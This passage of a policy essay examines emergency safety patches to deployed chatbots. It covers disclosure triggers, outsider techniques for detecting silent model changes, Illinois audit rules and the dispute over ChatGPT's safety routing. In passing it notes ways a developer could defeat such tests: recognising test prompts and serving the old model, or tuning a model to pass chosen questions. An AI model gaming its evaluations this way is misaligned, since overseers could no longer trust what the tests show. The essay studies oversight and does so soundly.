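AI rules often require developers to disclose or re-evaluate a "material" or "substantial" change but don't clearly define either term. Abraham and Bucknall propose three more specific triggers, each with its own consequence. The last two columns apply these triggers to the narrow and broad patches in the alcohol example.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the developer must do | Narrow patch | Broad patch |
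|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component | A change to the system prompt, a classifier, a router or another part around the weights | Disclose the change within a fixed period | Yes | Yes |
| Drift | Answers to a large set of test questions shift by more than a threshold | Update the documentation | Probably not, because few of the questions would concern drinking | Possibly |
| Capability | A large change in benchmark scores or refusals, or a new dangerous ability | Evaluate the model again in full | Very unlikely | Probably, because the model refuses far more |

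The component trigger is the most useful of the three for emergency patches. It depends only on what the developer changed, so the developer can decide whether to disclose a change without first measuring its effect. It would also apply to minor edits, such as a corrected spelling mistake in a prompt, so the log would be very long. Developers could list these edits only in the log and reserve banners and direct messages for changes that affect safety.

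Abraham and Bucknall don't specify how long the reporting period should be. For an emergency patch, it could end on the same day. A full evaluation takes much longer, so the developer would have to run it with the patch already in place. If the broad patch set off the capability trigger, the developer could reasonably have until the patch's expiry date to finish the evaluation.

The other two triggers depend on thresholds that nobody has agreed on yet. A developer might also train its model to do well on the chosen questions while its other answers drift. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the questions regularly or letting qualified outsiders use secret questions, but they expect this to reduce the problem, not eliminate it.

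### How outsiders can detect a change

If a developer discloses nothing, outsiders have to infer a change from the model's answers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests the more obvious ways to do this when a provider secretly serves a cheaper model, such as a quantized copy (one with less precisely stored weights).

Most of the methods did badly. Programs trained to recognise a model's writing style identified the quantized copies about 50% of the time, no better than chance. Earlier researchers had used the same approach to tell different models apart with about 98% accuracy. On a standard exam, one large Llama model scored 78.2% and its quantized copy scored 77.8%. When asked what they were, models gave little more than their family name and developer.

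Cai and colleagues also tried a statistical test that compares large samples of answers. When the substitute model wrote 20% of the answers, the test detected the substitution about 5% of the time, the same as its false alarm rate. A safety router or classifier would typically change far fewer than 20% of answers, so a test like this would almost certainly miss the change.

Two newer methods are much more sensitive, and both examine only the first token of an answer, which is a word or part of a word. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use a number that some services return with each answer. This is the log probability, the logarithm of the model's chance of choosing a given token. The method has four steps:

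1. The tester sends the letter "x" and asks for a one-token reply, with the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens.
2. The tester repeats this and averages the results for each token. The numbers fluctuate even when the model stays the same, partly because the servers process each request alongside other people's.
3. Later, the tester does the same again and calculates the average gap between the two sets, *S* = (1/*n*) Σ |*aᵢ* − *bᵢ*|. Here *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* are the earlier and later averages for token *i*, and *n* is the number of tokens.
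4. The tester shuffles all the replies into two random groups, many times over, and calculates *S* for each shuffle. If the random groups hardly ever differ as much as the real ones, something has probably changed.

Suppose one token's average moves from −0.5 to −0.8 and another's from −1.2 to −1.0. The gaps are 0.3 and 0.2, so *S* is 0.25. If only 1 in 1,000 shuffles gives an *S* that large, chance is an unlikely explanation.

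Many services do not return log probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, therefore designed a method that needs only the text of the answer:

1. The tester sets the temperature to its minimum, so that the model nearly always gives the same first token to the same prompt.
2. The tester tries many very short prompts, three times each, and keeps those that produce more than one answer. For these "border inputs", the model's two likeliest tokens are almost exactly tied.
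3. The tester sends each of five border inputs 50 times and records how often each answer appears.
4. Later, the tester sends each one three more times. Even a tiny change to the model tends to break the tie, so one of the two answers stops appearing.

One border input is not enough, because if two answers are equally likely, an unchanged model will give the same answer three times in a row a quarter of the time. The chance of this happening with all five inputs is (1/4)⁵, or about 1 in 1,000.

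| | Log probabilities | Border inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in controlled tests (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | 0.915 | 0.9 |
| Cost of checking one model every hour for a year, at GPT-4.1 prices | $0.14 | $2.20 |
| Services on which it can work | 23% of 710 | Up to 78% of 131 |
| Suspected changes in live services | 37 on 189 services in over four months | 8 on 53 services in 23 days |

The two accuracy figures come from slightly different sets of models. Both methods could usually detect a single step of extra training, a far smaller change than most real updates. A university or charity could also afford to use them to monitor hundreds of services.

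Confirming a suspected change is harder. In the log-probability study, Chauvin and colleagues asked four companies about changes the study had detected. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details. Public records confirmed one of the eight changes that border inputs revealed. The hosting company Together AI had noted in its changelog that it was redirecting requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model.

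Neither method shows what a company changed or why. A new chip, a cheaper copy of the model and an emergency safety patch can all trigger the same alarm. A company can also hinder the tests. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring replies of at least 16 tokens from its GPT-4.1 models when accessed through the OpenRouter gateway, which makes one-token checks more expensive. A dishonest company could recognise the test prompts and send them to the old version.

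More fundamentally, these methods are less likely to detect an emergency patch the more narrowly a developer limits it. They would probably detect an edit to the system prompt for every conversation, because it changes the text that the model reads before the "x". The narrow alcohol patch adds its instruction only to conversations about drinking, so the answer to "x" would stay the same. The methods also work through the API that programmers use, and a chatbot app does not normally let its users set the temperature or see log probabilities.

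Outsiders could detect a narrow patch by regularly asking questions about the danger it addresses. Every week, a medical charity might ask a chatbot the same 20 questions about giving up alcohol. At the rates in the example, the faulty version would leave out the warning about 12 times and the patched one at most once or twice. But the charity would have to choose the right subject in advance.

Outside testing might also break the company's rules. Six of the nine developers in Abraham and Bucknall's sample have terms that prohibit benchmarking or that they could use to prohibit it. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause, and press reports mentioned benchmarking among the reasons. Abraham and Bucknall want regulators to protect people who test models in good faith for research or oversight, perhaps on condition that they explain their methods and notify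 the company.

Researchers are still improving the tests. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (October 2026) presents a method for checking relays, intermediaries that pass customers' requests on to a model. The method compares a relay's answers with a reference fingerprint of the model the relay claims to offer. It also estimates what share of requests the relay sends to a substitute. The older statistical test failed when only some requests went to a substitute.

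Developers could provide some of the evidence outsiders need by running the model in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a chip that can prove which software and weights it is running. In Cai and colleagues' trial with a small model and 64 simultaneous requests, using one reduced the amount of text the system could produce in a given time by about 3% and increased the time to the first token by 16%. If a developer also published the hash of the weights it had evaluated, outsiders could confirm that it was serving the same ones. They could detect a prompt edit only if the proof also covered the prompt.

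### The audits that Illinois will require

Auditors can see records that outsiders can't. Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers, under a law that its governor signed on 6 July 2026. Neither California nor New York requires them (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

Each large developer must hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies as large, if that is later. Auditors need technical expertise in AI safety and must follow generally accepted auditing standards, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The developer must give them all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of documents it published with redactions. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the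 governor signed the bill, adds that the auditor's pay can't depend on the result.

The public will see much less, because the developer has to publish only a "high-level summary" of the auditor's report, within 30 days of receiving it (Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*).

An auditor might never look at an emergency patch. DLA Piper (2026) quotes the Act as requiring an audit of compliance with its section on frontier AI frameworks, the plans that large developers must publish for managing catastrophic risks. Skadden describes a wider audit that covers the Act's obligations and the developer's internal controls for meeting them. On either account, the auditor checks whether a company has followed rules that are mainly about catastrophes. A patch for bad advice about alcohol could easily fall outside those rules.

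The frameworks must cover internal governance, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. A developer could voluntarily bring its patches within the audit by committing in its framework to keep a change record for every emergency patch. The auditor would then have a reason to ask for those records and report any that were missing.

The law may also help when a company keeps no record. Davis Wright Tremaine describes a rule that large developers must let employees report concerns anonymously and give them monthly updates on those concerns. An engineer who saw a colleague change a live model without recording it could use that process, though the law may not protect reports about every kind of risk.

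## May users refuse or reverse the change once the emergency has passed?

A user who learns about a safety patch may want the old behaviour back. At first, the developer has good reason to refuse, because it has not had time to find out who would be safe without the patch. A few weeks later, that reason is much weaker. OpenAI and its users argued about this in September 2025, after ChatGPT began sending some messages to a different model from the one the user had picked.

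### The dispute over ChatGPT's safety routing

OpenAI had announced the routing on 2 September, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (OpenAI, 2025). It said it would "soon" send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. Reasoning models work through a problem before they answer, and OpenAI had found that they follow safety rules more consistently. The announcement gave no start date and did not mention a label or a way for users to decline.

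Two weeks later, in a post for OpenAI, Sam Altman described a principle that the company summed up as "Treat our adult users like adults". Under this principle, ChatGPT should, for example, flirt with an adult who asks it to and help an adult write a story that depicts a suicide.

On Saturday 27 September, users noticed that technical data attached to some of ChatGPT's replies listed an unfamiliar model, gpt-5-chat-safety. In *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, a pseudonymous user, Lex (2025), examined 48 exchanges to see what triggered the switch to this model. Lex, who called the chatbot Nexus, found that "Distil that last reply for me" went to the model Lex had chosen, while "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me" went to the safety model.

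Lex concluded that the router reacted to affection and to talk about the chatbot's persona. The evidence for this general rule is thin, because all the exchanges came from one person's test and earlier messages may have influenced the routing. But Lex's examples are enough to show that the router sometimes acted on messages with no obvious sign of distress.

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded on X that weekend in a statement that Willison (2025) posted on 28 September. He called the router a test and compared it to how ChatGPT already sent harder questions to reasoning models. He also described its scope as "sensitive and emotional topics". That covers break-ups and sad short stories, and The Decoder pointed out that it is much wider than acute distress.

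Turley said each switch lasted for a single message. If so, someone who asked GPT-4o for a recipe, mentioned that their late mother used to cook it, and then asked about oven temperatures should have had only the second reply from another model. However, a paying subscriber reported in *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, a post on OpenAI's forum, that their chat had stuck on a restricted version of GPT-5 whatever they typed, and that it would not discuss an imaginary dispute at a company. The subscriber suspected a bug, which seems plausible.

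OpenAI released its retrained default model, GPT-5 Instant, on 3 October. It continued to route sensitive messages away from GPT-4o and other non-reasoning models, but now sent them to GPT-5 Instant.

### What users could see and change

Users complained mainly that they could not easily tell when ChatGPT had switched models and could not stop it. Nield confirmed in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that users could not turn the routing off, and quoted one who wrote that "Adults deserve to choose the model that fits their workflow, context, and risk tolerance". Members of the #Keep4o movement told Fortune (2025) that they were worried about routing "without consent or notification". A petition with 3,850 signatures, *Bring Back Full Creative Freedom in ChatGPT*, asked for an "Adult Mode" that would bypass the router. Its organisers wrote that they wanted a choice and were not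 asking OpenAI to remove its safeguards.

By mid-October ChatGPT showed the note "Used GPT-5" under some replies. One participant quoted an OpenAI help page about the note in the replies to another forum post, Diana (2025), *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)*. Another replied that the phone app showed nothing, and that on a computer you had to hover over a tiny icon. Someone else complained in *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o* that the menu still showed GPT-4o after GPT-5 had answered.

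OpenAI also warned on the help page that a model can be wrong about which model it is, and told users to trust the label instead. Turley's suggestion to ask ChatGPT which model was active was therefore unreliable by OpenAI's own account.

It is harder to establish what adults can control now. As of 31 October 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, its guide to choosing a model, did not mention emotional routing, a label for it or an opt-out. The routing may have ended, or the guide may leave it out. Adults can add a Trusted Contact for extra support, according to OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*, and they have a setting to reduce sensitive content. OpenAI turns that setting off when it moves a teenager's account to the adult version. It describes the setting as a content filter, not a control over which model answers.

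Without a clear label, users also cannot tell a safeguard from a fault. In *GPT-5.5 thinking silently routed to 5.4 for 8 days*, a user who had selected one model in spring 2026 kept getting an older one. OpenAI's support staff could only pass the case on, and nothing in the exchange explains the cause. In the October 2025 thread, one participant was sure that OpenAI was rerouting messages to save money, on the evidence that GPT-5 cost less than GPT-4o. That evidence is weak, because a difference in price does not show why a particular message went to a particular model. OpenAI could have settled the question by publishing what triggered the router and how often.

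### Who should decide what risks an adult takes?

In October 2025, Altman defended adults' freedom after criticism of his plan to allow erotica for verified adults. He wrote that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" (Fortune, 2025) and compared the plan to the way society treats R-rated films. He also admitted that OpenAI's mental health restrictions had made ChatGPT "less useful/enjoyable to many users who had no mental health problems" (Sherwood News).

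OpenAI would make an exception for people in crisis, whom it would treat "very different from users who are not", according to Futurism. The argument for this is that severe distress can change what a person wants, so what they choose tonight may not be what they would choose next week. *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT*, by TechCrunch's Rebecca Bellan, reported that many experts and users had welcomed the safety features, while other users accused OpenAI of treating adults like children.

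The journalist Mike Elgan (2026) argues in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* that OpenAI protects adults too little. He says the version for teenagers proves the company can switch harmful features off and chooses to leave them on for everyone else. This does not quite follow, because a limit that suits a 14-year-old may insult a 40-year-old. But most adults would lose very little under some of the teenage version's rules, such as the ban on the chatbot suggesting that it has personal feelings for the user.

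People can also accept that someone should step in during a crisis and still object to a company deciding alone what counts as one. Lex wanted OpenAI to publish the exact categories of message that trigger the router. Future of Privacy Forum's *“Personality vs. Personalization” in AI Systems* recommends that companies redirect users when warning signs appear, and that they consult outside experts, such as psychologists, while developing a system. OpenAI consulted many clinicians and set up an expert council on well-being, but the council only gives advice, and OpenAI "remains accountable for the choices we make".

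Publishing the criteria would help more than giving clinicians the final say, which would not remove the difficulty because the clinicians OpenAI asked often disagreed about whether a reply was desirable. If the criteria were public, a bereavement charity could point out that people who mention a dead parent are usually not in danger, and OpenAI would have to respond.

### Soft and hard paternalism

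Philosophers use "soft paternalism" to mean protecting people from their own choices when those choices are impaired, for example by delirium, misinformation or pressure. Hard paternalism overrides a competent adult who understands a risk and accepts it. Mill's onlooker would move from soft to hard paternalism if he kept holding the man back after warning him about the bridge.

Soft paternalism is much easier to defend, and Altman evidently wanted to go no further than that, since he promised to help users achieve their long-term goals "without being paternalistic". But OpenAI's router had no way to assess competence. It sorted messages by subject and tone. A grieving person can be able to weigh up a decision, and so can some people who have suicidal thoughts. Someone in a manic episode may be unable to, yet sound delighted. A doctor who doubted a patient's competence would ask about the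 decision at hand, whereas the router switched models without any such questions.

It would also catch many people who are not in crisis, because crises are rare. False alarms are an even bigger problem for a router that judges single messages, since OpenAI estimates that only 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

What the router practises therefore depends on whom it catches:

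- If a man in a psychotic episode asks whether his neighbours are reading his mind, a switch to a more careful model is soft paternalism.
- If a novelist is writing a suicide scene, the switch protects her from nothing. It is a plain mistake, and she pays for it with a worse draft.
- If a widower knows that GPT-4o tends to flatter people and still prefers to talk to it about his wife, the switch is hard paternalism, because it overrides an informed choice.

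OpenAI intended soft paternalism, but the effect on the widower was hard paternalism, because he had no way to show that he understood the risk. It was a mild form, since he could still talk about his wife and get an answer, and the switch lasted for one message. But Mill's onlooker lets go for good after giving his warning, while the router would switch models again the next time the widower mentioned her.

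The developer could make such a router softer by having the app ask users, after a switch, whether they want to go back. The app would first explain that a more cautious model had answered, and why. It would not offer this choice to someone who had just described a plan to kill themselves. Tapping a button is poor evidence that a user is competent to decide, but it is better than having no evidence.

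Proof of age is a poor substitute because it does not show whether a user is well. The petitioners' "Adult Mode" would presumably be open to anyone who could prove they were over 18. Zane Shamblin, whose death is the subject of one of the suits against OpenAI, was 23.

### When someone else could get hurt

A user's consent can justify refusing or reversing the change only when the user alone would bear the risk. If a chatbot encourages a man to believe that his mother is spying on him, he cannot waive her safety by opting out of the change. In his posts, Altman consistently excludes harm to others from the freedom he offers adults.

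OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes a similar router for that kind of risk. When a request to the company's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex looks like dangerous hacking, the router sends it to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at cybersecurity. Users get a notice when this happens, and API users can see in their logs which model answered. Users can't switch the safeguard off themselves, but they can report mistakes and regain the stronger model by verifying their identity.

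Security researchers thus got a notice, an appeal and a way to return to the model they wanted. ChatGPT's users got only an inconspicuous label, though OpenAI had a weaker case for overriding them, because most of them were risking only their own well-being. Proof of identity reduces the danger from a hacker by making them easier to trace, but it would reveal almost nothing about the state of mind of someone in distress. This difference explains why OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT's users the same way to switch back, but not why the label was so hard to find.

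An opt-out for adults should therefore leave the checks for violence, weapons and hacking switched on. Risk to the user is hard to separate from risk to others, because a delusion that at first troubles only the user may later involve a neighbour. OpenAI's safety summaries, short notes about earlier conversations, could help ChatGPT notice such a change, since they cover both self-harm and harm to others. The notes scored an average of 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy in more than 4,000 evaluations, according to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). Some of them must contain mistakes, and the announcement mentions no way for users to read or correct them. OpenAI may not want to show a potential attacker what it has noticed, but an outside reviewer could check a disputed note on the user's behalf.

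### Five remedies compared

| Remedy | What it protects | What it fails to protect |
|---|---|---|
| Visible label | The user's knowledge of which model answered | The user's choice, since the change stays in place |
| Appeal | People whom the system flagged by mistake | Competent adults whom it flagged correctly, and anyone who cannot wait for an answer |
| Adult opt-out | Competent adults' freedom to take their own risks | Adults in crisis, and other people too if it covers violence |
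| Access to the older version | Familiar behaviour, including work that depends on it | Anyone the original fault could harm |
| Automatic expiry | Everyone, from a crude stopgap that nobody gets round to replacing | People at risk, if the fault is still there |

The label has the fewest drawbacks, and it makes the other remedies usable, because people cannot appeal against a switch they have not noticed. It should be visible on phones as well as computers. Its wording needs care, since a label reading "crisis model" would alarm the novelist and might humiliate someone actually in crisis.

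An appeal works best when the user can prove the relevant fact. OpenAI gives users the teenage version of ChatGPT when it is unsure of their age, and adults can undo this by proving their age, but no document can prove that a user is not in distress. An appeal against a router that switches models when a user seems distressed would also come too late for the message that triggered the switch, so it would mainly correct how the system treats that user in future.

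The opt-out is the most disputed remedy, because people at risk might be especially keen to use it. In the thread that Diana started, a participant who defended the routing wrote that some people may be able to steer GPT-4o safely but that "many people could not". OpenAI estimates that 1,500 in every million users show signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of them opt out, along with 5% of everyone else. Of every million users, about 50,000 would then have opted out, and 450 of those, fewer than one in a hundred, would be in that kind of danger. The petitioners could truthfully say that almost everyone who opted out was fine, and their opponents could reply, also truthfully, that nearly a third of the people in most danger had lost their protection.

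A developer could reduce the conflict by offering the opt-out only in the settings menu and delaying its effect by two days, so that nobody could use it on impulse during a crisis. The router would still activate if someone described a plan to kill themselves. This would free the novelist and the widower, who have the strongest complaints, though some users would object that it is not a real opt-out.

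The danger of an opt-out depends on which model the user returns to. By the clinicians' ratings, GPT-4o gave about twice as many undesired replies as the retrained GPT-5 in difficult conversations about self-harm. A user who refuses the router loses little protection if they stay on a retrained model, but much more if they go back to the older one.

In late 2025, OpenAI let subscribers keep GPT-4o but sent their sensitive messages to another model, so they lost GPT-4o for the conversations that some of them valued most. OpenAI later withdrew GPT-4o with about two weeks' notice, although Altman had promised "plenty of notice", according to BGR's *ChatGPT Plus Users Get Access To More Legacy Models*.

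Adults who dislike a safeguard can also leave ChatGPT. The participant who defended the routing suggested that Diana could train a private copy of GPT-4o through OpenAI's API or run an open model herself. Few people have the skills for this, but those who do can avoid the router. This supports a limited opt-out, because someone who stays in ChatGPT is still subject to its checks for violence and may still see a crisis line.

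The developer could reasonably provide the label and the appeal from the first day, and the opt-out once engineers have tested a proper repair. It should bring back the older version only for uses that the fault cannot make dangerous, such as a company's invoicing software. The expiry date should prompt a review rather than automatically switch off the patch.

### When a temporary measure stays in place

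Critics of emergency powers often argue that a measure left in place becomes ordinary policy, and then needs ordinary notice and justification. Both points are sound for AI models. Telling users delays nothing once the patch is running. On the first night a developer has to act on two doctors' letters and a few hundred tests, but a month later it has had time to count the system's mistakes and ask outsiders for advice, so it has no excuse for relying on the same thin evidence.

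A developer might reply that the emergency is not over, because people will still be discussing suicide with chatbots next year. That is a good reason to keep a safeguard, and one the developer can give publicly and in advance, as it would for any other permanent rule. The argument about lingering measures is compatible with keeping some emergency measures.

ChatGPT's routing was an unusual emergency measure because OpenAI had announced it 25 days before users noticed it. The case for urgency weakened further after the repair of 3 October. In a post that month, quoted by Defector, Altman wrote that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could safely relax the restrictions in most cases. Yet GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT for another 19 weeks, and OpenAI announced no end to the model's routing in its release notes from that period.

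By then the routing was ordinary policy, and OpenAI had a reasonable basis for it, because GPT-4o had never had the new training. OpenAI also had evidence that the model it switched people to gave better answers. But it did not publish how often the router picked the right messages, which was what users were complaining about. The results it released with its safety summaries in May 2026 were more relevant. In its tests of long conversations, safe replies had improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. OpenAI ran these tests itself, on cases it had chosen, but they at least measured whether the safeguard worked.

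A fixed time limit would avoid arguments about when an emergency has ended. An emergency patch could last two weeks, and the developer could renew it once for another two. To keep the patch longer, the developer would have to announce it as a permanent change, publish how often it affects people it wasn't meant for, and let users appeal. Any further obligations should depend on how much the patch takes away from users. Hardly anyone would want to opt out of one extra sentence advising heavy drinkers to see a doctor, so the company in the alcohol example could make its patch permanent with little more than a release note. A router that changes who seems to be answering when people talk about their grief needs a much fuller justification.
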